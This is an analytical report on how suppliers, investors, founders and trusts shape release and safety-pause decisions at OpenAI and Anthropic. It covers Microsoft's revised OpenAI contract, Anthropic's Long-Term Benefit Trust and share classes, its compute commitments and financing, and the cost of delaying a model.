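| Microsoft's licence | OpenAI's models and technology through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032, including those after AGI; research methods until AGI or 2030 | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 |
| Revenue share | Payments in both directions through 2030 | Continues until experts confirm AGI, with payments over a longer period | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
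| AGI clause | OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, and Microsoft could then lose access to later models | A panel of independent experts must confirm AGI | Gone |
| Azure purchases | Earlier commitments | A further $250 billion | No change announced |

In October 2025 Microsoft agreed to support OpenAI's restructuring and gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing business first. In return, OpenAI placed a very large order with Microsoft and extended Microsoft's access to its models by two years. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, which the old contract had stopped it from doing with OpenAI's research.

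The nonprofit also lost influence over Microsoft's licence to the models, which from October 2025 continued regardless of what the board or the experts decided about AGI. Not For Private Gain called the end of the nonprofit's special right to govern AGI "a poignant loss".

Dropping the rest of the clause in April 2026 probably did less harm. Under the October terms, confirmation of AGI would have ended both the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI could gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. People are likely to judge more honestly how powerful a system has become when billions of dollars do not depend on the answer.

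Microsoft's licence may leave a gap in the safety terms. The Safety and Security Committee has authority over OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, which do not include Microsoft. The companies have not published the contract terms that determine whether Microsoft could still release a model under its licence if the committee stopped it. The October 2025 announcement attaches "appropriate safety guardrails" to Microsoft's rights over models built after AGI but does not describe them, and the April 2026 announcement does not mention guardrails. Rosie Campbell's testimony about the early Bing release suggests that the gap could matter in practice.

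### How Amazon's deal forced the last change

OpenAI had already been moving some of its business away from Microsoft. In summer 2025 it agreed to use Google's cloud to run its services, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). In a much broader deal in February 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

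Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that their own agreement had not changed. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests, even when the requests came through Amazon. Frontier, the product Amazon had won the right to distribute, would also continue to run on Azure.

The word "stateless" may have let OpenAI and Amazon offer some services outside Microsoft's exclusive rights. An agent that works on a task for several days has to keep track of what it has done, so a service built around such agents might not be covered. The Information reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS could break the Azure contract, and that this led to the new negotiations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes themselves over several weeks.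 In a memo that leaked shortly before the announcement, OpenAI called customer demand since the Amazon deal "frankly staggering", Windows Central reported.

Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not go to court. It had a lot to lose from a lawsuit. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Microsoft also owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, and a long legal fight could have reduced the value of that stake.

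Microsoft also gained from the new contract. It had been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder, and the contract ended those payments. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were capped but no longer depended on when anyone declared AGI.

Exclusivity may also have become less valuable to Microsoft. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, noted that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic. His colleague Wes Miller thought the change would help with regulators concerned about customers being locked in to Microsoft. Amazon's deal explains why the companies renegotiated in April 2026, but Microsoft might not have given way so easily if it had still needed OpenAI as much as it did in 2023.

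### Freedom to sell and freedom to wait

OpenAI got out of an exclusive contract with Microsoft, which owned more than a quarter of it, helped by a rival supplier's offer. A supplier's hold on a developer can therefore weaken, at least when the developer is a very large customer. But OpenAI is still not independent of Microsoft, because it has to launch its products on Azure first and pay Microsoft part of its revenue through 2030. Amazon has also become a powerful supplier to OpenAI and a shareholder in it.

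The dispute was over where OpenAI could sell its models, and Amazon took OpenAI's side because it wanted to sell them. Amazon would have much less reason to help OpenAI hold a model back. A six-month delay would leave Amazon with less to sell and could lower the value of its shares in OpenAI. Amazon's own models might win a few customers in the meantime, but that gain would be small compared with the $50 billion it had planned to invest.

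The looser contract could still help indirectly with a safety decision, because Microsoft would have less leverage over OpenAI than it had in 2023. If Microsoft objected to a delay and began delivering computers late, OpenAI could move some of its work to Amazon or Google and keep selling its older models through them.

Nothing in the companies' published terms requires OpenAI to release a model or lets Microsoft forbid a delay. But the $250 billion Azure order may put more pressure on OpenAI's directors than a veto would, because they have to find the money whether or not Microsoft objects to their decisions.

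## Who votes at Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the founders and the suppliers

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors. They are outsiders with no shares in Anthropic and no seats on its board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The trustees cannot order anyone to delay a model. Amazon and Google have no vote on who the trustees are or which directors they choose. The founders have much more say than either company, and with enough support from other shareholders they may be able to remove the trust.

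### What the trust can do

Anthropic explained the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a response to a problem of accountability. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people other than shareholders, but only shareholders can elect, dismiss or sue those directors. Anthropic expected AI to bring very large harms and benefits to people who would never sign a contract with the company. It therefore created the Trust as a shareholder with no financial reason to prefer profit.

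The trustees hold a single Class T share, which lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop the company's decisions. But the trust can do so only by replacing directors who refuse to stop them.

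If the trustees wanted a six-month delay to the model that could help someone attack a power grid, they would have to persuade a majority of the board or elect new directors, who could still disagree with them. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop a release itself, which is much quicker. But Anthropic's trustees can dismiss a director without dismissing a fellow trustee.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. For instance, it wanted them to make sure that the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks even if a rival launched first.

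The trustees also receive advance notice of some major steps, including handing over a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's 2024 charter, found that the trust would get five days' warning before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. Five days may be enough if the trustees have already agreed what to do and have new directors ready. The notice about models could matter in dealings with suppliers because it might cover a licence like the one Microsoft has from OpenAI.

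These notices concern changes of ownership and transfers of technology, so a trustee would have to hear about an alarming test result from a director or an executive. OpenAI's directors learned in 2022 that they could not always rely on being told.

The trust is legally a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim rather than to benefit named people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's. Since it has no beneficiaries to hold the trustees to their duty, someone else needs the right to do so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers, explains that this right belongs to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Members of the public do not have it, although they are the main group the trust is supposed to protect.

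### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then, the trustees have chosen their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before each vote, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). This lets the company argue against a candidate, but the trustees do not need its permission.

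The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later. Only Shah, who chairs the trust, was still a trustee when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026.

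The other three trustees then were Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. Fontaine heads a think tank that studies national security, the Center for a New American Security. Anthropic linked his appointment to AI's growing importance in that field. Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in the summer of 2026. Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, only days before the filing (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, in January, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

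Half of the trustees had therefore served for less than five months when Anthropic made one of the largest ownership changes in its history. New trustees can do the job well, but they know less about the company and depend more on what its executives tell them.

The trustees' expertise has changed as well. Anthropic told investors that the trust was meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Unlike Christiano, none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be enough if its main job is to choose good directors, but it would be a weakness if the trustees ever had to judge for themselves whether the directors had misread a dangerous test result.

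Each founder's stake of about 240 million shares was worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. If a safety decision halved the share price, each founder would lose about $2 billion personally and $8 billion intended for good causes. Trustees hold no shares, so they would lose no money, though they might lose the goodwill of some powerful people.

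### How long the majority took

Anthropic planned an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, in its first investment documents in 2021. The committee was due to elect its first director in 2023, and Anthropic redesigned it in the meantime. The finished trust would get more board seats as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and would have a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic argued that young companies work best with simple governance, and that outside checks become more important as a company affects more people.

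The trust was slow to use its new rights. It was due to elect a director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of software executive Jay Kreps until May 2024. AI Lab Watch calculated that the trust could elect two of the board's five directors at the time from July 2024, and three from November 2024. The trust's appointees did not form a majority until 17 months after that November date.

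Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board on 14 April 2026. Anthropic emphasised his experience of getting new medicines safely through a heavily regulated industry. The board had seven seats by then. The trust's other appointees appear to have been Kreps, Reed Hastings of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, who had worked in the first Trump White House. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but loops concluded by elimination that the trust must have.

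Kreps left on 22 May, so the trust's majority lasted 38 days. The remaining board had three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

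The seat was still vacant on 7 October, when loops urged the trust to fill it. So for at least four and a half months, Dario Amodei could have settled a vote in which the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the other three did not. The trust still had the right to elect a majority, but that right gave it no practical control over such a vote.

The vacancy did not require any action by a supplier. Only the trust could fill the seat, and it may have wanted time to find a good candidate. But a board that has to approve risky models cannot always wait for the seat to be filled. A safeguard that depends on four votes is much weaker with three, particularly when the chief executive breaks ties.

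### Votes after the listing

Anthropic added new share classes when it went public in November 2026. The table uses the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Financial rights | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Full | One vote per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |
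| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. The founders' single Class F share carries enough votes to win it, no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

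Before the listing, investors who held voting preferred stock elected the director in Razavi's seat. The general vote now fills that seat too, so the founders can choose all three directors whom the trust does not. Going public therefore shifted power on the board from investors to the founders, while the trust kept its four seats.

Founder control is common among technology companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's founders can keep their influence with a smaller financial stake than most founders can, because Class F is separate from their financial holdings. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say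 in how to vote the Class F share.

The founders vote their 50.1% of the general vote as a group, so four of the seven are enough to decide. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If four founders left, any two of the remaining three could direct the whole share. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

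Employees have a smaller role. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. This appears to be the employees' vote on a designated director, cast through Class E stock. Rijo reports that employees who leave for a competitor lose this voting stock. If employees can reject the trust's choice for that seat, they could keep it empty for a while, leaving the trust with only three directors again. The vacancy might also spare the trust from appointing someone it did not want, but it would not help the trust win a board vote.

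Once Class F ends, Class A shares will carry the whole general vote. The board will then split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Staggered elections slow a hostile takeover. A buyer of most of the Class A stock might need three annual elections to replace all three shareholder-elected directors, and the trust would still choose the other four.

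Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would then face many public shareholders, who would find it much harder to act together than the seven founders do. The trust will therefore probably be freest some years from now, after Anthropic has made many of its most important decisions about powerful models.

For now, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and governance committee, which is told about new trustees in advance. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell, both appear to hold trust seats. The trust's directors may therefore have better access to information on safety questions than one would expect from their numbers alone.

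### Amazon and Google

Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4% stakes exclude the extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Shortly beforehand, Anthropic had projected slightly larger stakes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon's holding comes from earlier investments, including loans that converted into shares at the listing. Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the private sale alongside the public offering. At $83 a share, this came to about 120 million shares, or roughly 0.7% of the company.

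All of these shares are Class N, so Google gained no general votes with its extra $10 billion. Neither did AMD with its $2.5 billion or Broadcom with its $1 billion in the private sale. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the buyer then gets the votes. Amazon cannot gain a general vote by waiting or by buying more Class N stock.

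A single buyer of Amazon's whole stake would probably have only about 9% of the general vote. Class A probably makes up about two-thirds of Anthropic's shares, so the buyer would hold around 18% of the enlarged class, which has 49.9% of the general vote in total. The founders would still win every general vote on which they agreed.

In one situation, Amazon and Google could vote without selling their shares. Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on a charter change that would specifically harm that class's rights. Amazon and Google probably hold most of the Class N stock, so together they could block an attempt to remove its right to convert into voting shares. This protects the value of their investment but gives them no say in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

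The suppliers can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares. Amazon owns about 2.5 billion shares, around two and a half times as many as Anthropic and existing shareholders sold in the main public offering. A plan to sell even a fifth of them could lower the share price, which matters to employees who own stock and to Anthropic if it wants to raise more money. But it would also lower the value of Amazon's remaining shares. Suppliers can also apply pressure through financing terms and compute contracts, which don't depend on votes.

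Rijo reports that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%, but the figure in the prospectus is 14.6%. The two figures may be percentages of different totals. The prospectus figure covers shares that Anthropic has already issued. If the cap also counts stock options and other promised shares, and these add about 22% to the total, Amazon's holding would be 12%. Alternatively, the cap may limit what Amazon can acquire under one agreement, while the 14.6% includes everything it has bought since its first investment. Both explanations are guesses about how the cap works.

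Amazon has no general vote, whichever figure applies. A lower cap would slightly weaken its interest in a quick release, but a holding worth well over a hundred billion dollars still gives it plenty of reason to want one.

Lichtenberg notes that another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly a twentieth of the company, belong to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund can give away more when the company's share price rises, but its shares give it no say in choosing directors.

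### Could shareholders remove the trust?

Anthropic designed the trust so that shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The company called this power a failsafe and argued that nobody should expect to get an experimental structure right the first time. Morley and colleagues added that the power protects shareholders from the trustees. They said the majority required to use it would rise over time, because the commitment should be firmer as the technology becomes more powerful.

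The trust's designers saw this as a sensible precaution, but Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, saw it as a possible reason to disregard the trust altogether. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he objected that outsiders did not know how large the majority had to be or who held the votes. If the founders and a few friendly investors could reach the threshold, the trust would keep its powers only as long as they were content with how it used them.

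He later obtained the 2024 charter, which set the thresholds for changing the trust's rights in it. One route required 75% of the general voting power until November 2025 and 85% after that, excluding the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred shares. A second route required separate majorities of the founders' shares and of two groups of preferred stock. Under either route, at least three-quarters of the directors also had to agree. On a seven-member board this means six directors, so at least three of the four elected by the trust would have to agree to weaken it.

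That protection may not cover every route, because the charter sets out the rights of the Class T share, while a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who hold it. Stein-Perlman worried that shareholders could change the trust agreement to get around the charter's protections. When loops examined the charter as amended in September 2026, they found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any power to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

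The effect of an 85% threshold depends on what it counts. If it counts general voting power, Class A shareholders cannot remove the trust by themselves, because they have only 49.9%. The founders' Class F share supplies 50.1%, so they need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes:

*34.9 ÷ 49.9 = 69.9%*

The seven founders already own about 240 million shares each, a total of 1.68 billion, or roughly 15% of Class A. They would need support from about 65% of the remaining Class A stock. According to Rijo, two charities have also irrevocably given Dario Amodei the votes of their Anthropic shares, which would slightly reduce the support the founders need from other shareholders.

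If the threshold is based on shares outstanding instead, each Class N share counts as much as each Class A share, and the Class F share hardly matters. The founders then hold only about 10%. Amazon and Google together hold 28%, nearly twice the roughly 15% needed to block a change. Amazon alone holds 14.6%, just short of that, but in practice it could probably block a change too, because some small shareholders never vote.

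The table applies the 85% threshold to Anthropic's shares after the listing.

| What the 85% counts | Votes needed to remove the trust | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| General voting power, with the founders in agreement | Class F and about 70% of Class A | The founders, or just over 30% of Class A |
| General voting power, with the founders deadlocked | About 85% of Class A | Just over 15% of Class A |
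| General voting power, after Class F has ended | 85% of Class A | Just over 15% of Class A |
| All shares outstanding | Holders of 85% of the company | Amazon and Google together |

Amazon and Google could not remove the trust under any of these rules. If the rule counts shares outstanding, they could protect the trust from the founders, or ask for something in return for their support. But the 2024 charter counted only shares with a general vote, and a similar rule today would exclude Amazon and Google.

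Earlier commentary treated the override mainly as a protection for investors. Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's partly because a large majority of investors can end the trust (Fortune, 2026). If the threshold still counts general voting power, the listing has removed much of that protection by in effect giving the founders a veto. Investors cannot reach 85% while the founders oppose them, even if every other Class A shareholder votes to end the trust.

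Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that the 85% formula may no longer apply. Under that formula, employees would need about 55% of Class A on top of the founders' 15%. That would be more than a third of the whole company, which seems a lot given how much stock Anthropic has sold to outside investors. The 2026 terms may well have changed the threshold, perhaps adding a separate employee vote through Class E. If so, the founders would need fewer outside shareholders than the table suggests, and employees would have a decisive role.

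Such a rule would give Anthropic's staff a more formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023. Anthropic's employees could support the founders against the trust without threatening to resign. They could also withhold that support, and the trust might persuade them to do so if it had explained its reasons well.

The founders would also have reasons to hesitate before removing the trust. Doing so would be a public act at a listed company, and it would discredit a promise Anthropic has made to customers, staff and governments since its early days. The trustees can also act first, because the four directors they elect are enough to dismiss the chief executive. A direct confrontation could badly hurt both sides, which may encourage them to settle disagreements in private. Outsiders then could not tell how often the trustees had backed down.

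### What Anthropic has disclosed

For three years, the public could not see the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024 that most of the shareholders' power over the trust probably came from it. He was only slightly reassured when he obtained the charter, which contained no obvious trap but left most of his questions unanswered. In October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might have required the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Bilanz also described the trust as opaque.

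Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the agreement among the founders with its prospectus on 26 October 2026, as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Rijo's list of the other exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. A private company's voting agreement normally ends when the company goes public, so loops's concern about the voting agreement may no longer matter.

Publication of the trust agreement has settled the argument over secret terms, since anyone can now check the rules for changing the trust. The company also cannot reinterpret those rules without lawyers and journalists noticing. The prospectus settled several other questions, such as who owns the non-voting stock and when it converts. Stein-Perlman's deeper objection was that shareholders might be able to overrule the trustees, and Anthropic has never denied this. In 2023 the company answered that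 the trust was an experiment and that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". In the prospectus it defended the provisions for a future without Class T stock as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone not bound by the mission ever acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's rules on public benefit.

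Rules cannot show how the trustees behave, and the trust has published little about its own work. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. The assessment is the company's own, but the trustees contribute a two-page commentary at the end. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. A trustee who could not win a vote on the board could still use the commentary to tell shareholders and the public that the company had made a mistake.

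## Fixed compute bills, supplier loans and the use of several suppliers

Amazon and Google cannot elect Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic is committed to paying the two companies at least $231 billion over roughly the next decade, whoever sits on its board.

Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments in November 2026, nearly all for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, another $380.9 billion by the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay, because that amount depends on how much capacity its suppliers deliver, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

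Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that ordering too little capacity would send customers to competitors, and ordering too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. The company therefore plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This caution leaves some room to delay a model for safety reasons, since a delay reduces revenue much as weak demand does. There would be less room if demand were already weak when the delay came.

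### What Anthropic can cancel

The table covers Anthropic's four main cloud suppliers. The amounts and dates come from Sean and from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculated the last column, which compares a year of each contract with the supplier's total revenue.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How the contract can end early | Share of supplier's revenue |
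|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches it and does not put this right | 4.1% (Alphabet) |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not put this right | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered | 2.1% |
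| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 | 63% |

A safety pause would not release Anthropic from any of the first three contracts. Sean calculates that their minimum payments average about $34 billion a year, and these are the firmest part of the bill. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late, so Anthropic may be able to drop part of its order with Microsoft.

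About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain, because one side can end the contract or the contract depends on something that has not happened yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the example of a $34.9 billion order with the cloud company Lambda, which ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Other orders depend on whether a supplier can borrow enough to buy the chips. Most of these conditions concern the supplier's difficulties, so Anthropic could not count on them if it wanted to slow down. They also help very little at first, because only about $4.3 billion of the first year's payments is conditional or terminable.

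Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay only for what they use. Anthropic has been offering discounts to those that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, equal to less than two months of its compute commitments.

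The prospectus states the consequence: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". The commitments for the year to September 2027 are slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company has to grow just to pay for compute, before it pays its staff. The directors will know this when they discuss a delay, even if no supplier mentions it.

### Investment that depends on growth

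Some suppliers have also promised money that Anthropic receives only if it meets targets. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Anthropic could ask Google for up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Access depends on certain compute agreements with other companies and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer the money tied to revenue if Anthropic misses the target. (Rijo's figure of $30 billion may include the $10 billion that Google had already invested under the same agreement.)

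The target is based on revenue over the previous 12 months, so a delayed model would only slowly affect whether Anthropic met it. If Anthropic had delayed a model at the end of September 2026 and its revenue had then stayed at $17.0 billion a quarter for six months, its 12-month revenue would still have risen from roughly $35 billion to about $62 billion. If it had stopped all sales instead, the figure would have fallen to about $28.5 billion. The target is secret and may rise over time, so a delay could still cause Anthropic to miss it if Google had assumed very fast growth when setting it. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past.

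Anthropic can receive up to $15 billion in additional financing from Amazon, in steps of $5 billion, as it reaches milestones for compute capacity rather than revenue. Delaying a release would not by itself cause Anthropic to miss a milestone, but postponing new data centres during a long pause might. Each milestone Anthropic meets also commits it further to using and paying for Amazon's chips. The chip company AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares on similar terms, as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips.

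Amazon can also recover money through its older loans to Anthropic. According to Zinner, it held $6.2 billion of these interest-free loans, which had not converted into shares because conversion would have taken Amazon above its 12% ownership cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon can subtract the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Amazon can waive the cap, which may be how its stake reached 14.6%.

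The public listing made all of this less important. Google bought $10 billion of shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion, and both purchases counted towards money they had already promised, as Zinner explains. Anthropic received that $12.5 billion at once, with no further conditions to meet. About $27.5 billion remains conditional: $15 billion from Amazon, $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD. That is only about a quarter of what Anthropic raised in the listing.

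### Broadcom as landlord and lender

Broadcom designs chips and leases them to an Anthropic subsidiary. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only for the rent. When the quarterly rent is due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later, instead of cash. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter.

A note carries 9% annual interest if Anthropic issues it in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". With interest added quarterly, a $10 billion note would grow by about $930 million in its first year at 9% and by almost $1.4 billion at 13%.

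This loan could help Anthropic through a short pause, because it could put off part of its rent while it was earning less. But a pause long enough to leave Anthropic unable to pay its other debts might well count as a breach, and new borrowing would then become more expensive just when the company needed it. Broadcom would also be deciding how to treat a customer that was both its tenant and its borrower, and in which it had owned about $1 billion of shares since November 2026. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) notes that the prospectus warns of potential conflicts of interest from the loan.

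### What Anthropic blacked out

American securities rules let a company remove details from published contracts if it treats them as private and they are not important to investors. Anthropic used this rule heavily. Rijo found that it had removed the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's financing, the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's financing, and several of the prices at which loans convert into shares.

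Without the revenue targets, an outsider can see that Google may defer its money but cannot tell whether a six-month delay would bring Anthropic close to the point where Google could do so. The cloud contracts are even harder to assess. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits includes a chip lease and several financing agreements, but no cloud contract with Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX. The public knows these contracts only from Anthropic's summary in the prospectus. The summary might omit, for example, a term that gave Anthropic's place in the queue for new chips to another customer if Anthropic cut its orders.

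No filing shows a supplier using a contract right against a safety decision, and Zinner notes that the rights alone are not evidence of pressure. But a prospectus would not normally include a tense phone call, or a planned delay that the directors dropped after seeing the compute bill.

### How long Anthropic could afford to pause

Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing after fees. Its commitments for the year to September 2027 come to about $5.9 billion a month. With no revenue and no other costs, the proceeds would last about 20 months:

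*$117 billion ÷ $5.9 billion a month ≈ 20 months*

This calculation leaves out the money Anthropic already had. At the end of September 2026 it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, which brings the reserve to about $249 billion. The calculation also leaves out spending on staff, offices and other costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $0.6 billion, which imply expenses of about $17.5 billion for the quarter. Compute accounted for $9.9 billion of this, and a non-cash charge for matching donations accounted for $2.0 billion. The remaining $5.7 billion comes to about $1.9 billion a month.

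The compute bill also rises. The $380.9 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 averages $9.8 billion a month.

| Money available | Costs counted | Months it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Listing proceeds only | Compute at $5.9 billion a month | 20 |
| Proceeds and earlier cash | Compute at $5.9 billion a month | 42 |
| Proceeds and earlier cash | Compute and other costs, $7.8 billion a month | 32 |
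| Proceeds and earlier cash | The same, but with compute at $9.8 billion a month after the first year | 25 |

The last row is the most realistic, but it is probably too pessimistic because some of the later compute is conditional, the bill will rise gradually, and Anthropic pays part of its other costs in stock or as a percentage of sales. Broadcom's notes could also postpone some of the rent. Anthropic could therefore probably last about two years without any sales, provided that its lenders stayed calm and its staff did not leave.

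Ending the SpaceX contracts might not make the money last much longer. Anthropic's rent to SpaceX is due to reach about $3.1 billion a month, yet only $4.3 billion of the whole year's commitments is conditional or terminable. The $70.7 billion may therefore already exclude most of the rent for the months after Anthropic could first end the contracts.

Few safety decisions would stop all sales. In the power-grid example, Anthropic would hold back the new model and keep selling the older ones. If the danger became known after launch, it might have to withdraw a product that customers were already using. The next table compares these cases over six months, assuming that compute costs $35.4 billion and everything else $11.3 billion, whatever the directors decide. The 20% growth rate and the 40% product share are invented. For comparison, revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter.

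| Decision | Revenue over six months | Cash used | Share of the $249 billion reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay; revenue grows 20% a quarter | $44.8 billion | $1.9 billion | 1% |
| Delay one model; revenue stays at its third-quarter level | $33.9 billion | $12.8 billion | 5% |
| Withdraw a product that earns 40% of revenue | $20.3 billion | $26.3 billion | 11% |
| Stop all sales | None | $46.7 billion | 19% |

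On these assumptions, delaying one model for six months costs Anthropic about $10.9 billion compared with releasing it on time. The company can afford this. Withdrawing a product costs more than twice as much, and some of its customers would never come back. A withdrawal is also more visible, because people would lose a tool they had built their work around.

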